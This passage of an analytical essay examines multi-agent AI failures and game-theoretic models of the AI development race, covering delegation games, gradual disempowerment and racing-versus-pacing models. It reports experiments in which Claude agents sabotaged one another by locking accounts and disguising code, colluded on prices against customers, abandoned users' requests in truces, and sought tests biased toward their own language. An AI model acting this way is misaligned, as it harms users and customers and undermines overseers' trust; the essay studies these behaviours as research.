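This disagreement is partly about words, since the story depends on both failures. If the software stayed faithful without supervision, the boards would lose little by cancelling the meetings, and without competition they would have no reason to cancel them. Progress on either problem would help. Critch expected companies to work on alignment anyway, so he thought new researchers would do more good by studying how AI-run companies and countries could reach agreements. Christiano thought better alignment was the easiest way to reduce what a careful company has to give up.

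Kosoy added that aligned systems might solve the bargaining problem for us. Even systems that were bad at cooperating could design better successors, and they would have a reason to do so if they thought their rivals might do the same. This is plausible if each system can verify that its rivals have changed. Otherwise, a system in a social dilemma would do best by only pretending to change.

### How much does it cost to care about people?

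Christiano also argued that competition would take a very long time to squeeze out human values, because preserving them takes so few resources. He estimated that if most people save 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, about 31%.

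More generally, suppose an actor gives up a fraction c of its growth rate to look after people. When the others have grown by a factor of G, it has grown by G¹⁻ᶜ, so its size relative to theirs has fallen to G⁻ᶜ of its initial value. The table shows the results when the others have grown 10,000-fold.

| Growth rate given up | Growth of the careful actor | Relative size, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
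| 4% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 20% | 1,600-fold | 16% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

Even in the last row, the careful actor ends up a hundred times richer than it started. Unlike the artists on Alexander's island, it can fall behind without dying out. Falling behind becomes dangerous if richer rivals can seize the careful actor's property or outbid it for something scarce, such as land. Christiano therefore thought such competition was most likely to do harm through war and insecure property rights.

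Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried that in the early years a group that cared only about power might gain a temporary lead, and that others might copy its methods to keep up. Christiano didn't see why such a group would get ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain future influence. They didn't resolve the disagreement.

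Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that a few governments could stop the production web. Loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, and the leaders would be few enough to strike a deal. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance of human extinction this century from a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at most about 3%. These were personal estimates, not derived from a model.

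### Two cars and two routes

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, tried to separate the two kinds of failure mathematically. In a delegation game, each person has one AI agent, and only the agents act. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road.

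| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they tossed a coin to decide which got the autobahn to itself, each would get 4 on average. The cars are doing exactly what their passengers want, so the whole loss of 1 is due to a lack of cooperation.

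Now suppose the first passenger likes the sea, and values the beachfront road at 6 and the autobahn at 2, but the car lacks this information. Both cars take the autobahn as before, and congestion leaves the first passenger with −1 and the second with 3. With the right information about its passenger, the first car would have taken the beachfront road whatever the other car did, and both passengers would have got 6. This time the whole loss comes from misalignment, because aligned cars would have reached the best outcome without cooperating.

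| Average payoff to the passengers | Cars don't cooperate | Cars cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the autobahn, and the cars know it | 3 | 4 |
| One prefers the sea, but the car doesn't know | 1 | 4 |
| One prefers the sea, and the car knows it | 6 | 6 |

Misalignment can even help by accident. If both passengers prefer the autobahn but one car wrongly treats its passenger as someone who loves the sea, the cars take different roads and the average rises from 3 to 4.

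Sourbut and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much the people in any such game can lose. The limit adds up the effects of misalignment, mistakes by individual agents, failure to cooperate, and differences in how much weight each person's interests receive. If the agents are aligned, make no mistakes and weigh everyone equally, it simplifies to

loss ≤ (1 − C)(w\* − w₀),

where w\* is the best average payoff available, w₀ is the average at the worst equilibrium, and C measures cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two cars with passengers who both prefer the autobahn, the limit is (1 − C)(4 − 3). The loss is therefore at most 1 without cooperation and zero with full cooperation.

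They also proved that a lack of cooperation can destroy nearly all the achievable value even when each agent is perfectly aligned and competent. A prisoner's dilemma is enough to show this. Each owner might get 100 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect, while if only one defects, its owner gets 101 and the other gets 0. The only equilibrium is then mutual defection, which leaves both owners with 1 however loyal their agents are. So alignment and cooperation are separate factors, but the cooperation problem is the familiar one from 1950s game theory.

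Some other results favour Critch's side. In certain games, perfectly rational agents achieve the best possible outcome, but agents that make even tiny mistakes may end up close to the worst. In simulations of small random games, however, alignment affected the results more than competence did. Neither finding settles the dispute over the production web, which depends on how large each kind of failure would be in a real economy.

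### When the agents want the same thing

Agents can also fail together when their owners have no quarrel at all. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that first appeared as a preprint in 2018, listed five ways for systems with several agents to go wrong:

- *Accidental steering:* agents push a system past a limit together that none of them would have crossed alone.
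- *Coordination failure:* agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists spend their time competing for grants instead of doing research.
- *Adversarial optimisation:* one agent exploits the flaws in another's understanding of the world.
- *Input spoofing and filtering:* one agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence from it.
- *Goal co-option:* one agent takes control of the computer that another runs on and changes what it does.

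A commenter matched most of the list to existing ideas. To the commenter, coordination failure looked like a large prisoner's dilemma, and adversarial optimisation was a case of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone you employ to act in your interest. The commenter considered the last two items on the list special cases of adversarial optimisation and said computer security researchers already studied similar attacks. Only accidental steering was new to the commenter, who suspected somebody had studied that too. Manheim agreed there were many connections and thought tracing them all would be a large project.

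Accidental steering differs from a social dilemma because it can result from ignorance alone. Suppose a fish population can survive a catch of up to 100 tonnes a year, and ten fleets in different regions each take 12 tonnes without knowing about the others. The population collapses. Telling the fleets the limit solves the problem if one company owns them all, but it may not if they are rivals, because each would rather the others cut back.

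Manheim also mentions two simple programs that set prices on Amazon in response to each other and drove the price of an ordinary biology book up to tens of millions of dollars. If one program always charges 1% less than the other, and the other always charges 25% more than the first, the price rises by almost 24% each round, going from $100 to over $10 million in 55 rounds. Neither seller wanted this, and either could have prevented it by setting a maximum price, so it was a failure of design more than of incentives.

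*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. In *conflict*, agents with different but overlapping goals reach a Pareto-dominated outcome. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they should compete. Conflict includes overfishing and races to the bottom in regulation, so it covers most of what Alexander meant by a trap.

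One experiment demonstrated miscoordination between two language models that controlled cars. One was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it.

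This classification doesn't match the distinction between social dilemmas and strict coordination failures. The stag hunters' failure would usually count as conflict because their goals aren't identical, since one can catch a hare while the other goes hungry. Yet neither is tempted to exploit the other. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, while more capable systems could make conflict worse by pursuing their owners' advantage more effectively. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its owner could decide later where to eat.

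Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, take the restaurant example further. Several booking systems make reservations that nobody intends to use, restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices surge. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner. They argue that AI developers overlook this problem because they train and test each system against a world that doesn't react to it. When a system learns to exploit a pattern in people's behaviour, it gives them a reason to change that behaviour. The argument about testing is good, but the restaurant problem is still a social dilemma, since each diner gains by holding more reservations, whatever the others do.

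### Experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives more direct evidence from experiments with groups of the company's Claude models. One experiment produced an ordinary commons problem. Agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs and, with no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

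In another experiment, between three and eight agents acted as sellers with identical costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't talk, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The agents served their owners well by escaping the sellers' prisoner's dilemma, but their customers paid higher prices as a result.

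Other groups failed even though their members all wanted the same result. Anthropic gave four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong answer, but each also knew something the others didn't, and together these facts pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Incentives can't explain these failures, since no agent gained from withholding information.

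In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with two of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

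Both sides of the earlier dispute could cite this result. The conflict began with incompatible instructions, which supports Critch. But hardly anyone who asks for a program in another language wants the agent to attack colleagues' accounts, so Christiano could reasonably call the sabotage misalignment. The truces suggest that capable systems can often resolve such conflicts by bargaining, as Kosoy expected. They are weaker evidence about agents working for rival companies or countries, since these agents were copies of one model and had no rival owners.

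The truces could also work against an owner's interests. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which of the three languages ran fastest, and the losers gave up what their own users had asked for. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The most capable models did not always behave best, and Mythos-class models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

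Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. In one project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. This matters for safety because group decisions are more reliable when the members' mistakes are independent. If 30 agents each have an independent 10% chance of making a particular error, the chance that more than half of them make it is about four in a billion. If they always make the same choice, the chance is 10%. Agents can make the same error without affecting one another, so shared errors are neither an externality nor a collective action problem. But the tendency to make the same choices makes such problems more severe when the agents all flood the same system at once.

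Agents sometimes did better by working together. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computing, measured by the text it processed, and about half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. On the code that both had searched, the two approaches were about equally efficient, but they found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common.

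Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor aligning individual agents is enough by itself to produce coordination. The experiments support this for current models, although the newest ones did much better on several tests.

### Gradual disempowerment

The production web ends in extinction, but people might lose control of their societies less dramatically. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending, which mostly depends on earnings, makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems take over this work, people will no longer be needed and will lose much of their influence. States that live on oil revenue give some idea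 of what might follow, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

Competition drives the process, as in Critch's story. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that one institution may not be able to rescue another. If AI takes most people's jobs, a government could tax the profits and distribute the money, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. All this could happen while each AI system followed its instructions.

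The argument extends Alexander's point about firms and politicians having to please people. It also involves an externality that is easy to miss. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but it also slightly weakens everybody's bargaining power with employers and the state, and it doesn't bear that loss. Unlike lost wages, which are a price effect, lost political influence brings consumers no matching benefit.

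*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. It is also uncertain how bad the result would be. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from an absolute loss, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Christiano's question about the production web applies to the absolute loss, because an aligned system would not bid away the land its owner needs to live on.

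This answer is weaker for the relative version, and for people who own neither shares nor an AI system. Every AI system could faithfully serve its owner while everyone else lost the influence that their work had given them. The owners would be getting what they wanted, so they would not be in a trap. The others would be more like Pigou's farmer, whose neighbour's rabbits ate his crops.

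## What kind of game is the race to build advanced AI?

The race to build advanced AI could be a social dilemma, a strict coordination failure or no trap for the companies in it. The answer depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is and how quickly the companies notice and respond to their rivals' actions. Economists and philosophers have built several models of the race, and they disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about these two factors.

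### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that these payoffs assume a disaster affects all the teams equally.

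Suppose capabilities range evenly from 0 to μ, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A little more safety makes a team less likely to win but makes a win more likely to end well. With n teams and enmity e between them, these effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins.

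Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its own precautions, and at an enmity of 1 it will do so if it can win with any safety left. So the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, and if the top two teams are level, neither can keep any precautions without falling behind. The table shows the average risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

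| Teams | Risk if nobody knows the capabilities | Risk if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. Enmity matters even more than information in this example. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk in a two-team race to zero when capabilities are unknown and to about 42% when they are known. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

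The two-team race with unknown capabilities has only one equilibrium, in which both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. Each then has a 25% chance of winning safely, compared with 50% if both took every precaution. A team's best safety level is about 0.82 if its rival takes every precaution and 1/3 if its rival takes none. This is the pattern Cooper and John described, in which choices reinforce one another but too weakly to create a second equilibrium. A promise of full safety from one team would not end the race, because the other would still gain by taking fewer precautions.

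### Why race for something with a negative value?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

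In the model, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the market exceeds a critical size, but firms race anyway. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hurt a firm outside the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

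A simple example shows how this can happen. Two companies can each build AGI or pause. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and a disaster is worth −90 to both. Whoever builds AGI, there is a 20% chance of disaster. A company that builds alone can expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10,

so it would rather that nobody built anything, which is worth 0. But if its rival is building anyway, pausing is worth −26, because the company will either lose or die in the disaster. If it joins in, it is equally likely to win or lose, and its expected payoff is −18. The 20% chance of disaster costs it 18 in both cases and so makes no difference to the decision.

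*The Suicide Region*, by Tan, reaches a similar result with a model of the United States and China. Because both countries would share the ruin, it drops out of the comparison, and each speeds up even though both acknowledge the danger. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) finds that reckless development can occur even if every player values winning much less than it fears being wiped out. In that model, players with different attitudes to the risk choose the same restrictions, so a more worried player isn't necessarily more careful.

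These models may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions to reach AGI first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that people can behave this way without being hypocritical or misjudging the odds. The models may also explain why companies ask for regulation that would bind them all.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In the example above, a company whose rival has paused would get −10 by building and 0 by pausing, so it would pause too. That makes the example a stag hunt, and if both companies build, they are at the worse of its two equilibria. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. A 2025 RAND report on international competition over AGI, for instance, uses the phrase in its title.

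*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, works out when each description fits. If winning is worth W, a disaster costs D and the probability of disaster is p, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative, and the game is therefore a stag hunt, when p is greater than

W / (W + D).

The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter on the post thought some leaders might value winning about as much as they fear disaster, since they may see advanced AI as their only chance of escaping death from old age. The threshold would then be 50%.

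The payoff from losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, because the formula covers only building against a rival that has paused. This undercuts the common argument that fear of what a rival would do with AGI makes restraint impossible. But this fear does affect how sure a company must be that its rival will pause. In the example with a 20% risk, a company should pause if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −50 instead of −10, it needs to be 71% sure. A company also needs to be surer when the risk is just above the threshold: about 90% sure at a risk of 11%, with losing again worth −10.

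The post's main model assumes that the risk is the same whether one company builds or both do, and the classification is very sensitive to this assumption. The table keeps the payoffs from the example and changes only the risks. If both companies pause, each always gets 0.

| Risk if one builds | Risk if both build | Building alone | Pausing while the other builds | Both building | Type of game |
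|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −10 | −26 | −18 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 20% | 5 | −14 | −18 | Chicken |
| 20% | 36% | −10 | −26 | −32.4 | Pausing is always best |

In the third row, a company without a rival has time to be careful, so building alone is fairly safe and racing isn't. Each company wants to build if the other pauses, but would rather pause than race. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It has two equilibria in which one company builds and the other pauses, and each company prefers the one in which it builds.

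In the last row, each company's AI has its own 20% chance of causing a disaster, even if that company loses the race. Joining the race then adds so much danger that a company does better to pause whatever its rival does. The post discusses this possibility in its comments. With these payoffs, the game is a stag hunt only if each company's risk is between 10% and about 11%. Above that, the companies have no reason to race. So the argument that a company might as well join the race works only if its entry adds little to the total risk.

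### Racing and pacing

Companies can change speed as they develop AI, so a one-off choice between building and pausing leaves out much of the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment. They published the paper that September, soon after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" of AI.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability grows at that speed. A *safety threshold*, which represents progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the rate at which disasters occur while the leader is above the threshold. It can rise as the leader gets further above the threshold,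 but in the simplest case it is a constant λ.

If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂),

where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less, so both earn more if they advance together. Future profits count for less, at a discount rate r.

Suppose both firms start exactly on the safety threshold. They can *pace*, which means advancing together at speed g and staying out of danger. Their profits then grow at the rate g(α − β), and each firm's total discounted profits, as a multiple of its initial yearly profit, are

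P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they both race at full speed forever, profits grow faster but may stop at any moment, and the total is

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Comparing the two formulas shows that pacing pays at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the extra risk of losing everything, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth both get by racing together.

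Fudenberg and Koh then asked which behaviour is an equilibrium when each firm's choices depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. There are three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is twice β, the discount rate is three times β, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. With β at 10% a year, the cutoffs are 5% and 10%. The table gives each firm's total profits, measured in years of initial profit.

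| Yearly hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.00 | 4.35 | Racing | 26% |
| 7% | 4.00 | 3.70 | Racing and pacing | 50% |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | Pacing | 70% |

The lower cutoff is exactly the point at which both firms start to earn more by pacing than by racing. So there is no range of hazards in which both would earn more by pacing but can't sustain it, and in this version of the model the race is never a social dilemma. This is because a firm that breaks away can't gain on its rival, which sees the move at once and speeds up too, so breaking away earns the firm no more than joint racing would.

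In the middle region, firms that race are in a strict coordination failure. At a hazard of 7%, each firm earns 3.70 when both race and would earn 4.00 if both paced, but neither can fix this by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the problem with a firm that has a small lead. In the yearly version of their example, at a hazard of 9%, the firm is on the safety threshold and ahead of its rival by a year of full-speed work. If it paces while its rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after two years and the race resumes. The first firm earns 3.40 this way and 3.45 by racing from the start.

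Racing breaks down in the third region because a firm can drop back and leave its rival alone in the lead, with sole control over the risk. By waiting at the safety threshold, the rival gives up growth at the rate (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ. If λ is larger than (1 − g)α, waiting for a while is worthwhile even if the other firm never slows down. A plan to race whatever happens is therefore not credible, because a firm alone in the lead would want to stop.

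Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If the threshold in the example rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, because a firm would gain less by advancing faster than the threshold rises. But in the model, this progress doesn't depend on what the firms do. The model also has only two firms, and both know the hazard exactly. Real companies disagree widely about the hazard, so they might not agree on which region they are in.

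### What rivals can see

The finding that there is no social dilemma depends on each firm seeing its rival's progress immediately. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals may learn of an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between developing an AI model and deploying it. Until the model is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it affects neither profits nor risk.

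A firm can now race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts to race too, the first firm has a lasting lead. In the example with a hazard of 7%, pacing survives if the lag is no more than about two years. With a lag of three years, a firm that breaks away while its rival paces can expect 4.11, compared with 4.00 from pacing. Both firms have this incentive, but if both break away, each gets 3.70. The lag has made the race a social dilemma, although the technology is no more dangerous than before.

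Pacing is an equilibrium with a lag of up to about ten and a half months if the hazard is 6%, and up to about six years if it is 9%. At 10% or more, pacing is an equilibrium with any lag, because a head start isn't worth the danger. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium with any lag, so the problem of moving from racing to pacing remains.

Information about rivals thus makes the race safer in this model, but more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The teams in that model choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other. They can learn only how close the race is, and they take less care when it is close. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so a firm thinking of speeding up has to expect its rival to speed up too.

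In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that visibility can also backfire. In their model, two firms each advance at full speed until they stop for good. A firm that hasn't yet stopped compares the hazard with the percentage increase in profits from a little more progress. Once the hazard is larger, the firm prefers to stop if its rival does. If each firm sees the other's decisions immediately, both stop by that point. If news travels slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes. If it travels moderately fast, each may be tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop.

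*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a different model, in which the labs have no chance to respond. Each of three labs chooses a share of its computing power for research and keeps it throughout a dangerous "takeoff" period, which runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1%.

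As in the race with unknown capabilities, a careful lab here can't rely on the others to be equally careful. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a similar response in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where competitors also slow down when one firm credibly commits to going slower. Restraint by one firm can therefore help even in a race with a single bad equilibrium, although Gan finds that it achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

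Gan also separates two reasons why the labs go too fast. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, as in Tullock's contests. With the baseline numbers, the labs as a group would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points. A lab that counted only its own third of the danger would want a reduction of 0.75 points. At the speed of the race, a month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.3 points, but the labs still don't delay. The contest for the prize must account for the gap between 0.75 and 8.3 points.

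This suggests that rivalry is a much larger part of the problem than the shared danger, but the result depends on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The split also depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe probability. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

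### Racers and outsiders

All these models measure success by what the racers want. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, though a catastrophe that ended an AI company's profits would presumably also do considerable damage to the rest of society. They note that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about the rest of society.

At a hazard of 3% a year, both firms race and prefer racing to pacing, so they are not trapping each other. But everyone else faces a 26% chance of disaster within ten years, without having chosen it or being paid for it. This risk is an ordinary externality, like the damage from Pigou's rabbits, and helping the firms coordinate with each other would not remove it.

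The example also shows roughly how little damage to outsiders would outweigh the firms' gain from racing. Racing earns the two firms about 0.7 years of initial profit more than pacing does. Discounted at the firms' own rate of 30%, the expected damage to everyone else is about 9% of the damage a disaster would do. So racing does more harm than good if a disaster would do outsiders more damage than about 7.7 years of one firm's initial profits. This leaves out what customers gain from faster progress, which could be large. But 30% is a very high discount rate to apply to other people's lives, and a lower one would make racing look worse.

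Coordination among the firms can even work against the public. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh found an arrangement in which the firms take turns at risky development and each therefore expects a higher payoff than it would from pacing. Neither firm has a reason to break the arrangement. Pacing would have been safe, but under this arrangement the public bears some of the danger of each firm's turn.

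Gan explicitly separates racers from outsiders. The common rule in the model maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out both the benefits to customers and the losses of people who own no part of a lab. The 4.1% risk that remains under the rule is therefore what the labs would accept for themselves. A society might judge that risk differently, and one that valued the benefits of AI highly might want to go either faster or slower than the rule.

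A firm can be in a trap with its rivals and also cause an externality for the public. At a hazard of 7%, moving from racing to pacing would help the firms and everyone who fears a disaster. At 3%, the firms would want something in return for slowing down. Asking only whether the firms are trapped would miss this second case, in which the public may need protection from firms that are getting what they want.

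### Is racing really in the racers' interest?

The models so far assume that the racers know what they stand to gain and lose. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people often infer the payoffs from the behaviour. They see companies and countries going fast and conclude that going fast must be in their interest. But the behaviour alone doesn't show this. Chess champions might play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

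Her other image is of cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can do the same. Each horse could be full of treasure or enemy agents. Seeing other cities pull in horses is not a good enough reason to want the biggest one in your own square.

Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify doing serious harm to others and giving up on persuading their rivals to slow down. Both arguments require that the incentives are those of a race, not just that people are racing. Some governments have already assumed that they are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author, recounts that in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The paper argues that people who favour racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and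 neglect the alternatives.

If they are right, some racing could be a plain mistake, which is neither an externality nor a collective action problem. Suppose the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example is 12% a year but both firms believe it is 3%. They race because they expect 4.35 instead of 4.00, but racing is actually worth 3.13. Once both learned the true hazard, racing would no longer be an equilibrium, so better evidence could solve their problem. If the true hazard were 7%, better evidence would help but might not be enough, because racing would still be an equilibrium even if both firms knew this.

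Racing is not in itself good evidence of a mistake, though. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that a firm can rationally join a race it wishes nobody had started. People who disagree about whether racing is wise may also value the outcomes differently. For example, some leaders hope AI will keep them alive. The companies also know more than outsiders about their own technology and profits, although nobody has much experience of the kind of disaster that would settle the argument.

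A firm can also judge the danger correctly but misjudge its rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would each like to stop immediately if the other does too. Each suspects that the other might be a fanatic who will never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, the firms race until disaster strikes, even if neither is a fanatic. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. If it is weak, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

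Company leaders' public statements fit this picture fairly well. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

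That reading is plausible, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would also say they preferred a joint pause. The two games differ only after the pause has begun, when each company must decide whether to secretly resume development. Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests he expects some would.

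## Does the newer vocabulary hide who and what causes the harm?

The newer vocabulary can hide who and what causes the harm, especially when people offer "Moloch" or "the race" as an explanation and look no further. A company that says its rivals force it to hurry is defending its conduct as well as describing its situation. Whether the defence holds depends on facts such as how large the danger is and how the rivals would respond to a pause, and calling the situation a race doesn't establish any of them. Critics have made a similar complaint about "externality".

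### A new name for an old problem

In an article, Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about the environment, described climate change and other environmental problems as "Moloch traps". Each country gains from burning fossil fuels, and a country that stopped alone would lose the energy and still suffer from the warming that others cause. Several readers asked why she hadn't simply called this a collective action problem. One looked up "Moloch trap", found hardly anyone using it, and feared that it was just more jargon.

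The name of a problem affects what people find when they look it up. Someone who searches for "collective action problem" soon comes across Ostrom and the villages that managed their own pastures. Someone who searches for "Moloch trap" finds Alexander's essay, where he ends by hoping for a superintelligent AI that would protect human values from competition. One reader thought that by borrowing the name, Ritchie seemed to endorse that remedy too. Another replied that an idea should be judged by whether it is good, not by who had it first.

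People who use the older term don't necessarily know the literature better, though. One person who insisted on "collective action problem" recommended private ownership wherever possible, then admitted to not having read Ostrom's book yet. Ostrom begins that book by criticising people who think private property, or state control, is the only answer.

Ritchie also compared the traps to zero-sum games, and several readers corrected her. A zero-sum game, like poker, has no outcome that is better for everyone, so it can't be a trap.

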